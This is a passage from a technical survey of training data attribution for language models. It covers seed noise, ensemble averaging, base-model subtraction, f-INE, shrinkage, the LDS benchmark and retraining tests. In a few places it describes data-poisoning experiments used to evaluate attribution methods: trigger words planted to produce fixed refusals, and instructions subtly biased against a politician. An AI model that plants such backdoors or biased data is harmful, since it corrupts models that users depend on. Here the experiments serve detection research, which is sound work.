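The row around the passage also differed from the twin's row, so Speck and Shepard isolated the passage by comparing the two runs that had seen a story. Fifty steps later, each run predicted its own story better than the other run did. The difference in loss was 0.039 for the made-up story and 0.044 for the true one, with the same sign for all eight seeds. At the end of training, the estimates were +0.0095 and −0.0093, neither distinguishable from zero.

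With eight seeds, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a final effect of 0.025 for the made-up story and 0.079 for the true one. It would probably have detected the made-up story's early effect if that had lasted at full strength. But the true story's early effect was only 0.044, well below 0.079, so the experiment is only weak evidence that this effect faded.

These limits imply noise of about 0.022 and 0.069 per comparison. If the two final estimates happened to be the true effects, a single comparison would get the sign wrong 33% and 45% of the time, and reliable detection would take roughly 40 and 425 comparisons. At 9.8 hours per run, the second figure is nearly a year of computing for one passage, one query and a model that is tiny by current standards. (This again assumes normal noise and independent comparisons.)

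The choice of comparison also mattered. When Speck and Shepard compared injected runs with their twins instead, the largest final effect was 0.052, for a run tested on a passage it had never seen. The effect was statistically significant and had the same sign for all eight seeds, but they attribute it to drift shared by the injected runs. An effect with a consistent sign across seeds can therefore still be attributed to the wrong text.

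The runs also show that training can amplify a small change. The gap in training loss between an injected run and its twin fell to about 0.00007 ten steps after the replacement, grew more than a hundredfold by step 300, and then slowly declined. The gap followed much the same curve for both stories and for the random characters. By the end of training, the distance in parameter space between an injected model and its twin was 44% of the distance between two models with different seeds, again almost regardless of the passage's content.

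But an injected model and its twin still behaved much alike. Speck and Shepard averaged the parameters of two models in varying proportions and measured how much the loss rose. It rose by 0.15 between an injected model and its twin, about 3% of the 4.93 rise between models with different seeds. Distance in parameter space would therefore have greatly overstated the passage's importance.

Speck and Shepard tested one pair of stories at one early point in training, and they added the loss comparison after planning the study. The effect of a passage placed near the end of training would have had less time to fade.

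### Small effects that can still be measured

Training on a text repeatedly makes it easier to detect. When Hayes and colleagues trained the 140-million-parameter model on the same texts for ten epochs, the success of their attack rose from 0.573 after the first epoch to 0.797 after the last. In a smaller model, two epochs on half the data gave 0.744, compared with 0.620 for one epoch on all of it, although the total number of training tokens was the same. Texts were also easier to detect if they appeared late in training, were longer, or contained rare words.

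A text can measurably affect a model without being memorised word for word. Hayes and colleagues took the texts that their attack had correctly and most confidently identified as training data, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and calculated how likely it was to produce the next 50. Even for the most extractable text, it would have taken over 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of producing them. A valuation that relied on finding verbatim copies in the model's output would therefore miss these texts.

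Holding more of the training run fixed also makes small effects visible, as in the clear result fifty steps after the injection, but effects measured this way may not hold in a new run.

Measuring groups of texts is the most practical option for large corpora. If 100 texts each contribute 0.1$\sigma$ in the same direction and their effects add up, removing all of them changes the loss by 10$\sigma$, and a single comparison would almost always show the correct sign. If their signs are random, the total is typically about 1$\sigma$. Real groups fall between these two figures, or above 10$\sigma$ when the texts are redundant.

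## Calibrating scores by averaging, testing and shrinking

Grouping texts makes small effects visible by adding them up. The alternative is to keep scoring single texts but reduce the noise, or at least report its size. Methods range from averaging a few scores to retraining the model to test a sample of removals, and each corrects a different kind of error.

### Averaging over models, checkpoints and projections

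Suppose that someone computes a score $E$ times, that each score has noise variance $\sigma^2$, and that the noise in any two scores has correlation $\rho$. The noise variance of their average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{E}\right)$$

If each score has a noise variance of 4, averaging ten scores with independent noise reduces the variance to 0.4. If the noise in any two scores has a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten reduces the variance only to 2.2, and averaging more can't reduce it below 2. Averaging also doesn't remove any bias that the scores share.

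Which noise averaging removes depends on what is averaged. Averaging over random projections removes projection noise but leaves training noise, since all the scores come from the same model. Checkpoints from one run share their initial parameters and data order, so their errors are correlated. Separately trained models share neither, but they take the most compute to produce.

K and Søgaard measured how much separate models help. They averaged scores over 20 models, repeated this with 20 different models, and compared the two sets of averages. These are the rank correlations, with those between single models for comparison:

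| Method | Digits, single models | Digits, averages of 20 | Letters, single models | Letters, averages of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.050 | 0.130 | 0.001 | −0.009 |
| Influence functions | 0.035 | −0.004 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Ideal TracIn | 0.485 | 0.709 | 0.566 | 0.873 |
| Checkpoint TracIn | 0.746 | 0.936 | 0.931 | 0.988 |

Averaging made TracIn more stable, but not influence functions. Even for ideal TracIn, the gain was smaller than the formula predicts. On the digits, its Pearson correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.67, whereas averaging 20 independent scores should have raised it to about 0.93. This is possibly because the noise differs between test images. If some images have a stable signal and others have almost none, averaging mainly helps the first group.

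Averaged scores did better in the poisoning test described earlier. K and Søgaard had marked 100 of the 1,000 training images of digits, and even influence functions passed on these when averaged over 20 models, though they failed on the letters. Scores from single models varied widely on both datasets.

Influence functions could pass the poisoning test on the digits, even though their averaged rankings did not agree in the stability test, because the poisoning test averages over image pairs as well as models. It pools 10,000 pairs, from 100 training images and 100 test images, and the marked images share a strong effect. Averaged scores can therefore identify a poisoned group even when they give almost no reliable information about a single image.

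Training 20 models takes too much compute for most language model work. *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests two substitutes. One applies dropout to a trained model, switching off a random tenth of the units in certain layers to give a slightly different model each time. With TRAK on small image classifiers, five trained models with dropout reached a higher LDS than 25 separately trained models without it. The other fine-tunes several LoRA adapters on random halves of the data. For a small transformer that generates music, one base model with three adapters matched five separate models and cut training time by 78% and scoring time by 61%.

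These variants share most of their training history, so averaging over them cannot remove the noise from initial parameters and data order. They probably help by reducing a different error. In TRAK, using dropout only to compute $Q$, the weights that depend on how well the model predicts each training example, gave about the same LDS as also using it for the gradients. This suggests that much of the gain came from making $Q$ steadier. The researchers tested influence functions and plain gradient comparisons only on handwritten digits, because these methods worked too poorly on the harder tasks.

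### Subtracting the base model's score

Averaging cannot remove an error that appears in every score. In fine-tuning, one such error comes from the pretrained model. A fine-tuning text and a query that are both about London may have similar gradients before fine-tuning starts, and that similarity remains in the final score even if the text taught the model nothing new about the query.

Wu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution for Large Language Models with Fitting Error Consideration*, correct for this with a method called Debias and Denoise Attribution. Let $s(z,q;\theta)$ be the dot product of the two gradients at parameters $\theta$. The method averages this over the checkpoints from $N$ epochs of fine-tuning and subtracts its value at the base model $\theta_0$:

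$$s_{\text{corrected}}(z,q) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s(z,q;\theta_i) - s(z,q;\theta_0)$$

To trace an error, a last step subtracts a text's score for outputs without the error from its corrected score for outputs that contain it.

For the test, Wu and colleagues planted errors in XSum, a dataset of 204,054 news articles with one-sentence summaries. They replaced four place names with others, such as "England" with "China", in half of the summaries that contained them, which changed about 2% of the dataset. After fine-tuning three models of about 7 billion parameters each, they measured how well the scores separated the altered examples from the rest by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen altered example scores higher than an unaltered one.

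The AUC averaged 0.92 for Llama 2, 0.90 for Qwen2 and 0.87 for Mistral. (The average of 91.64% in the paper's abstract is the Llama 2 figure.) For Llama 2, a version of TracIn averaged 0.57 and BM25, which only matches words, averaged 0.74. Removing parts of the method shows where the gain comes from, again for Llama 2 and the England–China error:

| Version | AUC | Top 500 examples with the right error |
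|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.93 | 71% |
| One checkpoint instead of an average | 0.85 | 46% |
| No subtraction of the base model's score | 0.68 | 16% |

Subtracting the base model's score mattered more than averaging. The second row uses only the fifth-epoch checkpoint, so a better checkpoint might have narrowed that gap.

The subtraction suits this task because the planted errors were new to the model, but it doesn't generally make scores better estimates of each text's contribution. Suppose one text's score rises from 0.5 at the base model to 0.6 after fine-tuning, and another's rises from 0 to 0.3. The corrected scores are 0.1 and 0.3, so the second text now ranks higher, although a small training step on the first would still lower the query loss more. Wu and colleagues did not retrain models without the top-scoring texts, so their results show that the method finds planted errors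 but not that it measures how much each one contributed.

### Scoring with perturbed models

Pan, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DAUNCE*, use an ensemble in place of the inverse curvature matrix. They start from a trained model and repeat four steps $K$ times:

1. Draw a random subset of the training data.
2. Give every example in the subset a random weight.
3. Train the model briefly on an objective that pushes it towards some examples and away from others, according to their weights.
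4. Record the loss of the resulting model on each training example and each query.

The score is the covariance of the two losses over the $K$ models, the same formula that Kreer and colleagues use with randomly sampled parameters.

The covariance works because the curvature determines how far the random weights can move the parameters. If example $i$ has a random weight $w_i$ with mean zero, then near the trained parameters the perturbation shifts them by

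$$\Delta\theta = H^{-1}\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\nabla L(z_i)$$

The covariance of two losses over many draws then has the form of the influence function. The proof assumes that the weights have a variance of 1 and that the average outer product of the gradients equals the Hessian. But the paper draws each $w_i$ uniformly between −1 and 1, which gives a variance of 1/3, so the covariance would be a third of the influence score. This factor doesn't change rankings, but it matters to anyone who reads the score as a loss difference.

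In their experiments, Pan and colleagues used the correlation instead of the covariance because it gave a slightly higher LDS on CIFAR-10 (0.130 against 0.124). Correlations are not in units of loss, so these scores can only rank examples. With 200 perturbed models, the method outperformed single-model TRAK and LoGra and did about as well as EK-FAC. A curve fitted to the LDS reaches 90% of its limit at about 27 models, as expected if adding models reduces sampling noise but not the method's bias.

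The sampling noise is large compared with the effect of one text. If two losses are unrelated, their correlation over 100 models has a standard deviation of about 0.1. Among 20,000 unrelated training examples with independent noise, the highest correlation would be about 0.4 by chance. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.001 would take a million models.

Pan and colleagues used 100 perturbed models to score 20,000 fine-tuning examples for a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and for an 8-billion-parameter model on instruction following. Each perturbed model was a LoRA adapter trained for 30 steps. When they removed the top-ranked examples and fine-tuned again, the mathematics model lost more correct answers than when they used LoGra's ranking. On instruction following, their method was slightly behind LoGra after 5,000 removals and ahead only when more than a quarter of the data was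 removed.

The method needs losses but no gradients, so it works on models that users can only reach through an interface. Pan and colleagues fine-tuned several of OpenAI's GPT models on 5,000 questions, 500 of which contained a trigger word and had a fixed refusal as the answer. With 50 perturbed versions of each model, the top-ranked examples for triggered refusals included examples with the trigger. The scores cover only the fine-tuning data that the user supplied, not OpenAI's own training data. Because all the perturbed versions of a model start from the same trained model, the spread between them doesn't show how the scores would change in a new training run.

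### Testing against no effect

Even with an average, the user can't tell whether a score could be zero. *f-INE* defines influence as the outcome of a hypothesis test. The test compares the distribution of a measurement, such as the query loss, over many hypothetical training runs with a text and many without it. If the two distributions are hard to tell apart, the text has little influence.

A test that tries to tell them apart can make two mistakes. It can conclude that the text was missing when it was present, with probability $\alpha$, or that it was present when it was missing, with probability $\beta$. If both distributions are normal with the same standard deviation, every choice of threshold gives the same value of

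$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) - \Phi^{-1}(\beta)$$

The Gaussian influence $\mu$ is the difference between the two means divided by the standard deviation, so it measures a contribution in units of training noise. For example, $\mu$ is about 1 when $\alpha = \beta = 0.31$.

Distributions of other shapes need more than one number. The paper compares an example whose removal always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points with one that has the same average effect, but whose removal raises accuracy by 1 point in a tenth of runs. Someone who trains once would notice only the first, while someone who trains many models and keeps the best would care more about the second. The paper argues that a single number is still enough for neural networks, because training combines many small steps, so the result is approximately normal by a version of the central limit theorem.

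Estimating $\mu$ directly would take hundreds of training runs, so the f-INE algorithm uses one run plus an auxiliary model with different initial parameters. At each checkpoint, it adds the text to a random batch and averages the dot products of the batch's gradients with the query gradient. It does the same for a second batch without the text. It then subtracts the auxiliary model's value from both results to remove trends that the two models share. With 100 checkpoints, this gives 100 values with the text and 100 without. The algorithm tries every threshold between the smallest and largest value, calculates $\mu$ at each, and keeps the $\mu$ furthest from zero.

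The main test fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on LIMA, a small collection of instructions, with 50 added instructions whose answers were subtly biased against Joe Biden. A second version targeted abortion. For the Biden data, the top 20% of f-INE's ranking contained over 60% of the biased instructions, compared with 44% for LESS and 20% expected by chance. Across three seeds, f-INE's coefficient of variation over the full dataset averaged 64% lower than LESS's. On mislabelled digits, f-INE did about as well as TracIn.

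These results show that f-INE is useful for finding poisoned instructions, but not that its scores measure variation between training runs. Both models train on the full dataset, so neither is ever trained without the text. The algorithm's values vary because the batches differ and because the model changes during training. A text that helps only because of one run's initial parameters could look helpful at all 100 checkpoints and still do harm in the next run. Differences in initial parameters caused most of the noise in the digits experiment by Nguyen and colleagues. The score also depends on batch size. If batch sampling causes most of the variation, a batch four times as large would roughly halve $\mu$.

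Taking the largest value over all thresholds adds a bias away from zero. Suppose a text has no effect, but one of the 100 values with the text lies above some high threshold, compared with four of the 100 without it. Such a difference easily arises by chance, but it gives $\mu = 2.33 - 1.75 = 0.58$. If one series has no values above the threshold, the formula gives infinity, so an implementation needs some cut-off. The published pseudocode makes the bias worse by subtracting the auxiliary model's value for the first batch from both series. This cancels some sampling noise in the series with the text but not in the other, so the two series can have different spreads even if the text does nothing.

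This bias may also explain some of the improvement in stability. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean, so shifting all the scores away from zero lowers it. Scores of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 from three seeds have a coefficient of 2.3. Adding 1 to each lowers it to 0.14 without adding any information.

A permutation test would show how large the bias is. The test randomly swaps the values with and without the text at each checkpoint, recomputes the largest $\mu$, and repeats this many times. A score is evidence of an effect only if it exceeds, say, 95% of the recomputed maxima. The test is valid only if the two series would look alike without an effect, so the algorithm would also have to treat both batches in the same way. At a 5% error rate, the test would still flag about 50,000 of a million texts that have no effect.

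### Shrinking scores towards zero

A noisy score is on average too far from zero, so the best estimate is smaller than the score. If the true values are normally distributed around zero with variance $\tau^2$ and the score has independent normal noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the expected true value is

$$\hat{c} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,s$$

The fraction is the reliability from the comparison between training runs. With a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 4, a score of 3 gives these estimates:

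| Scores averaged | Noise variance left | Share of the score kept | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 20% | 0.6 | −1.2 to 2.4 |
| 10, correlation 0.5 | 2.2 | 31% | 0.9 | −0.7 to 2.6 |
| 10, independent | 0.4 | 71% | 2.1 | 1.1 to 3.2 |

Only the last interval excludes zero.

Estimating the signal and noise variances takes at least two independently trained models. If both score the same texts, the covariance between the two sets of scores estimates the signal variance, and the rest of each set's variance is noise. Multiplying every score by the same fraction leaves the ranking unchanged, but the ranking can change when some scores are noisier than others and so shrink more. With a signal variance of 1, a score of 3 with noise variance 4 shrinks to 0.6, while a score of 1.5 with noise variance 0.5 shrinks only to 1.0.

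Contributions probably have heavier tails than a normal distribution, in which case the formula shrinks the most important ones too much. More fundamentally, the calculation treats any bias that all the models share, such as a tendency to score long texts higher, as signal. Shrinkage then gives a good estimate of a text's average score, but that average may still be a poor estimate of the text's contribution.

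### Fitting scores to measured effects

Correcting such a bias requires some true effects to compare with. One could remove a random sample of texts, retrain the model without each of them over enough seeds, and fit a line:

$$c_i = a + b\,s_i + e_i$$

Here $c_i$ is the measured contribution of text $i$, $s_i$ is its score, and $e_i$ is the remaining error. The slope $b$ converts scores into loss differences, which corrects constant factors such as a missing $1/N$. It also shrinks the scores, because noise in them flattens the fitted line. A slope close to zero would mean that the scores are poor predictors of the contributions. Rubinstein and Hopkins also adjust the size of scores, but they derive their correction from the curvature instead of fitting it to retraining results.

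As of December 2026, no published study appears to fit gradient-based scores for language models to retraining effects in this way. Li and colleagues' 2,550 runs of GPT2-small provide nearly all the data needed to do so. They chose the 50 removed examples at random before computing any scores, so the sample doesn't favour high-scoring texts. They also averaged both scores and effects over all 50 seeds. For one setting of LoGra, the scores had a correlation of 0.365 with the measured effects (interval 0.353 to 0.377).

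This narrow interval is for the average correlation over 487 queries, and the uncertainty about any one text is much greater. If 0.365 is treated as a linear correlation, the scores explain 13% of the variation in measured effects, and the typical error of a fitted prediction would be 93% of the error from giving every text the same value. Some of that error is noise in the measured effects, but the scores would still narrow the estimate for a single text only slightly. Li and colleagues calculated the correlation separately for each query, so the result also doesn't show whether one slope would work for all queries.

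Lee and colleagues plotted predicted against measured effects for 384 pairs of a removed subset and a query in each 100-step window. They standardised both quantities for each query, which removes the slope and offset that a calibration needs, but they released the scores, the lists of removed blocks and the retraining results. Other researchers could therefore fit calibration lines without training another model. Those lines would apply to removals of 1% of the blocks, and single texts would need their own measurements.

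A group's predicted effect is the sum of its examples' scores, so one badly calibrated outlier can also spoil it even if the other scores are good, as *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) points out. A test that removes only the top-ranked examples is less demanding because it depends on which examples rank highest, not on the size of their scores.

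Conformal prediction could use the same retrained sample to provide intervals without assuming normal noise. The method keeps 50 of the retrained texts out of the fit and sorts the absolute errors of their predictions. An interval that extends by the 46th smallest error on either side of a new prediction then contains the measured effect at least 90% of the time. This guarantee holds for texts drawn at random from the same corpus, but not for a text picked because it had the highest score. The interval is for the measured effect, including any training noise left in the measurement.

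There also appear to be no published conformal intervals for attribution scores. Existing work instead uses influence functions to approximate conformal prediction. *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction at Scale via Influence Functions* (2022) does this to avoid the retraining that conformal prediction would otherwise need to measure a model's uncertainty about its predictions. *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence* (2025) does the same for networks that predict numbers.

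### Choosing a value that noise disturbs less

The remedies so far try to estimate a given contribution more accurately. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, instead look for a definition of value whose rankings survive noise. They use the Banzhaf value from game theory. If $U(S)$ is the performance of a model trained on subset $S$, the value of example $i$ among $n$ examples is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S \not\ni i}\left[U(S\cup\{i\})-U(S)\right]$$

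The Banzhaf value weights every subset equally, whereas the Shapley value gives equal weight to every subset size. Most subsets contain about half the data, so the Banzhaf value mostly measures what an example adds to about half of the training set.

Unlike Shapley values, Banzhaf values don't add up to the total gain. Suppose a corpus has three copies of an article, and the first copy added lowers the query loss by 0.78, the second by 0.02 and the third by nothing. The Shapley value of each copy is about 0.27, and the three sum to 0.80. The Banzhaf value of each is 0.78/4 + 0.02/2 = 0.205, and the three sum to 0.615.

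Wang and Jia compare definitions by their safety margin, the smallest total change in the performance scores that could reverse the order of two examples. They consider only pairs whose average difference is at least $t$ at every subset size. For 20 examples, the margin is $t$ for leave-one-out, about $13t$ for Shapley and $512t$ for Banzhaf, and they prove that no other value in a broad class has a larger margin than Banzhaf. But the total change covers all $2^{20}$ subsets. If the error is the same size for every subset, Banzhaf's margin allows an error of $t/2$ per subset, regardless of the number of examples. The result is also a worst-case guarantee, while training noise is random.

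The Banzhaf value takes comparatively little compute to estimate. As in Feldman and Zhang's scheme, one can compare models trained with and without each example, but the models are trained on random subsets that include each example with probability one half. Every model contributes to the estimate for every example, so the number of models needed for a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of examples.

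Wang and Jia valued 20 CIFAR-10 images, five of them mislabelled, with each of five training seeds. The average rank correlation between seeds was 0.856 for Banzhaf values, 0.038 for Shapley values and 0.001 for leave-one-out. They also trained classifiers on 13 larger datasets, sampling high-value examples more often. Banzhaf values gave the best accuracy, or tied for it, on 11 of these datasets, but were best at detecting wrong labels on only six. On one of the other seven, a fraud dataset, Shapley values were clearly better at detection, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.65 against 0.47.

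The estimate is more stable partly because it measures a text's effect on random halves of the corpus rather than on the whole. A text can add a lot to one half and nothing to the whole if the other half covers the same material. Measuring the effect of removing a text from the full corpus still requires the leave-one-out effect, however noisy it is. Estimating the effect on halves would also require training a language model on many of them, which is only practical for small models or for fine-tuning.

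## Checking scores against retrained models

A score can be stable across training runs and still poorly predict the effect of removing the data. Testing the prediction requires retraining, and most papers use the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which tests predictions on large random subsets of the training data. The result depends on how many subsets and seeds the researchers use, so LDS figures from different papers are often not comparable. Other tests remove or plant particular texts, and can rank the same methods differently.

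### The LDS formula

The subsets usually contain half the training examples each. Let $G_q(S_m)$ be the summed scores for query $q$ and subset $S_m$, and $F_q(S_m)$ the retrained model's output, such as the negative of the query loss, averaged over several seeds. With $M$ subsets and $Q$ queries,

$$\text{LDS}=\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\text{Corr}_m\big(\text{rank}\,G_q(S_m),\;\text{rank}\,F_q(S_m)\big)$$

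Suppose four subsets have summed scores of 2.1, 1.4, 0.9 and 0.3, and the models retrained on them have query losses of 1.10, 1.00, 1.25 and 1.30. The first subset scores higher than the second, but the second gives the lower loss. The other two are ranked correctly, and the rank correlation is 0.8.

### How training noise lowers the result

Averaging over a few seeds leaves some training noise in the measured outputs, and even a perfect method cannot predict it. Let $\lambda$ be the variance between seeds divided by the variance between subsets. With $R$ seeds per subset, Vary and colleagues show that the expected correlation is

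$$\rho_{\text{measured}}=\frac{\rho_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

With the ratio of 3.43 given earlier for the CIFAR-10 classifier, a true correlation of 0.5 appears as $0.5/\sqrt{4.43}\approx 0.24$ with one seed. The table shows how the same correlation would appear for all three models:

| Model | Noise-to-signal ratio | 1 seed | 5 seeds | 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 3.43 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
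| GPT-2 small | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| BERT | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

The noise lowers the expected score, so adding more subsets doesn't help. For methods tested on the same retrained models, scores drop by about the same proportion, so the ranking should mostly stay the same. But a method that scores 0.39 with five seeds in one paper could be as good as a method that scores 0.46 with twenty seeds in another.

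The correction needs only two seeds per subset. The disagreement between the two runs gives an estimate of the noise variance, and subtracting half of it from the variance of the two-run averages leaves the signal variance. For example, if the signal variance is 1 and the noise variance is 3.43, the averages have a variance of 1 + 3.43/2 = 2.715. A true correlation of 0.5 then appears as 0.30, and multiplying by $\sqrt{2.715}$ restores it. On CIFAR-10, the correction removed much of the bias that remained after averaging 20 seeds. Vary and colleagues prove error bounds under which halving the error takes about four times as many training runs with the correction and eight times as many with plain averaging.

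Most published results are not corrected for noise, and they often use five seeds. To compare a new method with them, one can estimate the noise from two seeds and calculate the uncorrected result that five would have given. In the tests on the three models, this was as accurate as using five seeds and took 2 to 5 times fewer training runs.

These formulas apply to the ordinary correlation. Converting the result to a rank correlation assumes that predictions and outputs are jointly normal. This assumption did not hold exactly for the language models, but the conversion was accurate to within 0.006 across 220 combinations of dataset, method and number of seeds.

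### Too few subsets and too few scoring models

The rank correlation is also biased when there are few subsets. If $\tau$ is Kendall's correlation, which counts how many pairs are in the same order, the expected result is too high by

$$\frac{3(\tau-\rho)}{M+1}$$

For normally distributed data with a Spearman rank correlation $\rho$ of 0.5, Kendall's $\tau$ is about 0.35. The sample rank correlation $\hat\rho$ then has a bias of −0.09 with four subsets and −0.014 with 32. Averaging over more queries reduces the random error but not this bias, because the bias usually has the same sign for every query. An unbiased estimate of $\rho$ is $[(M+1)\hat\rho-3\hat\tau]/(M-2)$, where $M$ is the number of subsets and $\hat\tau$ is the sample value of $\tau$.

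With this correction, four subsets of CIFAR-10 gave an LDS within about 3% of the value from 300 subsets, and 32 subsets were as accurate as 96 without it. But the four-subset result still took 160 training runs, because Vary and colleagues averaged 40 seeds per subset. They also averaged over 2,000 queries, and four subsets would give very little information about any single query.

The scores are noisy too, and averaging them over several trained models usually raises the LDS. Let $c$ be the noise-to-signal ratio of the scores. The LDS of a large ensemble of $E$ models can then be forecast from a small one of $K$:

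$$\rho_E\approx\rho_K\sqrt{\frac{1+c/K}{1+c/E}}$$

If $c=2$ and scores from two models have an LDS of 0.30, scores from ten should have an LDS of 0.39. Forecasts from two models were within 0.008 of the measured values, except for single-model TRAK on CIFAR-10, which needed five models. Unlike the correction for training noise, this forecast estimates the LDS of better scores than the researcher has. A researcher who can score with only one model should therefore report the LDS for one model.

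### What a high LDS leaves open

Suppose contributions add up and training has no noise. Then the correlation over random subsets of equal size, computed on raw values instead of ranks, equals the correlation between scores and contributions over individual examples. A few large contributions can dominate this correlation.

For instance, suppose 100 of 10,000 examples have contributions of +1 or −1, and the rest have contributions of +0.01 or −0.01, with equal numbers of each sign. If a method gets the 100 large contributions right but gives every other example the wrong sign, the correlation between its scores and the true contributions is still 0.98, even though 99% of the signs are wrong.

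The LDS doesn't change if every score is rescaled by the same positive factor. It also doesn't change if the same constant is added to every score, because all the subsets are the same size. A method could therefore have a perfect LDS even if it scored every text as helpful, and a curator who used it to remove texts with negative scores would remove nothing.

The procedure also measures effects on models trained on half the data, averaged over runs. MAGIC's LDS of 0.96–0.97 was measured by removing 1% of the data from a run with fixed randomness, so it can't be compared with these figures.

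### Removing a grammatical rule or a fact

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether high-scoring texts contain what the model needed to learn. They trained GPT-2 models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained new ones from scratch without the sentences that showed a certain grammatical phenomenon. They kept the queries that the original model got right and the retrained model got wrong. For each, they counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences had been removed.

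Each query was a pair of sentences, such as "The boy hurt himself" and the incorrect "The boy hurt herself". The researchers subtracted a training sentence's score for the incorrect version from its score for the correct one, which should cancel whatever the two versions have in common. The last three columns give the percentage of the top ten that came from the removed set:

| Phenomenon | Accuracy, all data | Accuracy, filtered data | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
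|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "all cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |

K-FAC did best on all four phenomena, and GradSim, which takes the cosine of projected gradients without a curvature correction, was usually the weakest. For the second and fourth phenomena, ranking by the correct sentence alone, without subtracting the incorrect one, found far fewer of the removed texts. Outside such a test, there is often no matching incorrect sentence to subtract.

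BM25, the keyword search method, found the removed sentences for "himself" and "herself" 100% of the time. The design almost guarantees this, because the researchers chose those sentences by their word forms, and the two versions of a query differ in one of those forms. BM25 matched the best gradient method on "Which girls ran?" and did worse on the other two phenomena.

Facts were harder to isolate. The researchers removed sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and many that mentioned only one. Accuracy on facts with enough support in the data fell only from 18.8% to 15.1% for the main corpus and from 20.5% to 17.3% for Wikipedia. At most 35% of the top ten sentences from the main corpus mentioned both parts, and at most 26% of those from Wikipedia did. BM25 did worse than the gradient methods here, partly because the subtraction left it with little to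 match except the answer.

Because the comparison used only one seed, some of the apparent forgetting is probably training noise. The Wikipedia model lost 261 facts after filtering but gained 158 others. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that some gains occurred because filtering removed competing answers. But if the gains were mostly random, a similar number of the losses could be random too, and we would have no reason to expect the removed sentences to rank at the top for those facts.

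Many of the other high-scoring sentences were indirectly relevant, as "the boy hurt his knee" is to "the boy hurt himself". In an experiment cited by Sindlinger and colleagues, Dai and colleagues removed the most influential sentences that did not contain the phenomenon. Accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number at random, so at least some of these sentences contributed. Others look more like artefacts. For Wikipedia facts, 22% of K-FAC's top ten were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", probably because scaling gradients to unit length gives a single name in a short text more weight.

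### Invented facts and keyword search

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, which it could not have learned anywhere else. Some facts described functions that always return the same value, and others gave rules for sorting objects into two queues. They varied the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50. For the functions, they also added decoys, which copied the query's wording and gave the same answer but described a different function.

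If $N$ documents teach a fact, recall is the share of them among the $N$ highest-scoring documents. Each cell gives the average recall with standard scoring and, after the arrow, with two changes that the researchers tested:

| Method | Functions | Functions with decoys | Sorting rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product of gradients | 0.07 → 1.00 | 0.00 → 0.99 | 0.04 → 0.31 |
| EK-FAC | 0.59 → 1.00 | 0.06 → 1.00 | 0.19 → 0.55 |
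| TrackStar | 0.14 → 0.96 | 0.03 → 0.13 | 0.07 → 0.32 |
| TracIn with projected gradients | 0.14 → 1.00 | 0.04 → 0.99 | 0.06 → 0.32 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The first change keeps tokens from scoring low just because the model already predicts them well. It replaces the usual loss with the negative log-odds, $-\log[p/(1-p)]$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct token. The gradient of this loss lacks the factor $1-p$, which shrinks the usual gradient when $p$ is close to 1. The second change averages the scores of only the ten highest-scoring tokens in a document, so the rest of the text doesn't dilute them.

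Length explains part of the failure with decoys. The standard score averages over tokens, and a decoy has about 12 tokens while a real document has about 250. Summing the token scores instead of averaging them raised EK-FAC's recall from 0.06 to 0.44 without changing the loss.

BM25 did so well because the names of the functions and the properties in the rules appear in both the query and the right documents. But a method can find the documents that state a fact without measuring how much each one contributed. When 50 documents state the same fact, the correct score for each may be low, as with the two copies of the article in the earlier example.

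Yu and colleagues show how far apart the two goals can be. They fine-tuned a model with 300 million parameters on 1.56 million examples from an older benchmark that marks which examples state each fact. For 50 facts, they removed 11,522 examples chosen in different ways and retrained:

| Removed examples | Share of marked examples included | Fall in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| All the marked examples | 100% | 9 |
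| BM25 | 76% | 15 |
| TRAK, standard | 13% | 8 |
| TRAK, log-odds | 24% | 40 |
| EK-FAC, standard | 17% | 30 |
| EK-FAC, log-odds and top ten tokens | 28% | 46 |

BM25 is far better at finding marked examples, but removing EK-FAC's selection lowers accuracy much more. Part of that drop is not specific to the tested facts. Removing EK-FAC's selection also lowered accuracy on other facts of the same kind by 14 points, compared with 2 points for BM25's, so it probably included examples that taught the model what sort of answer to give. The means for EK-FAC and TRAK come from eight training seeds, and those for BM25 and the marked examples come from three. With standard errors of 5 and 3 points, the difference between BM25 and the marked examples could easily be noise.

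### Tests based on applications

In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared attribution methods with simpler ones on three practical tasks. No method was best at all three.

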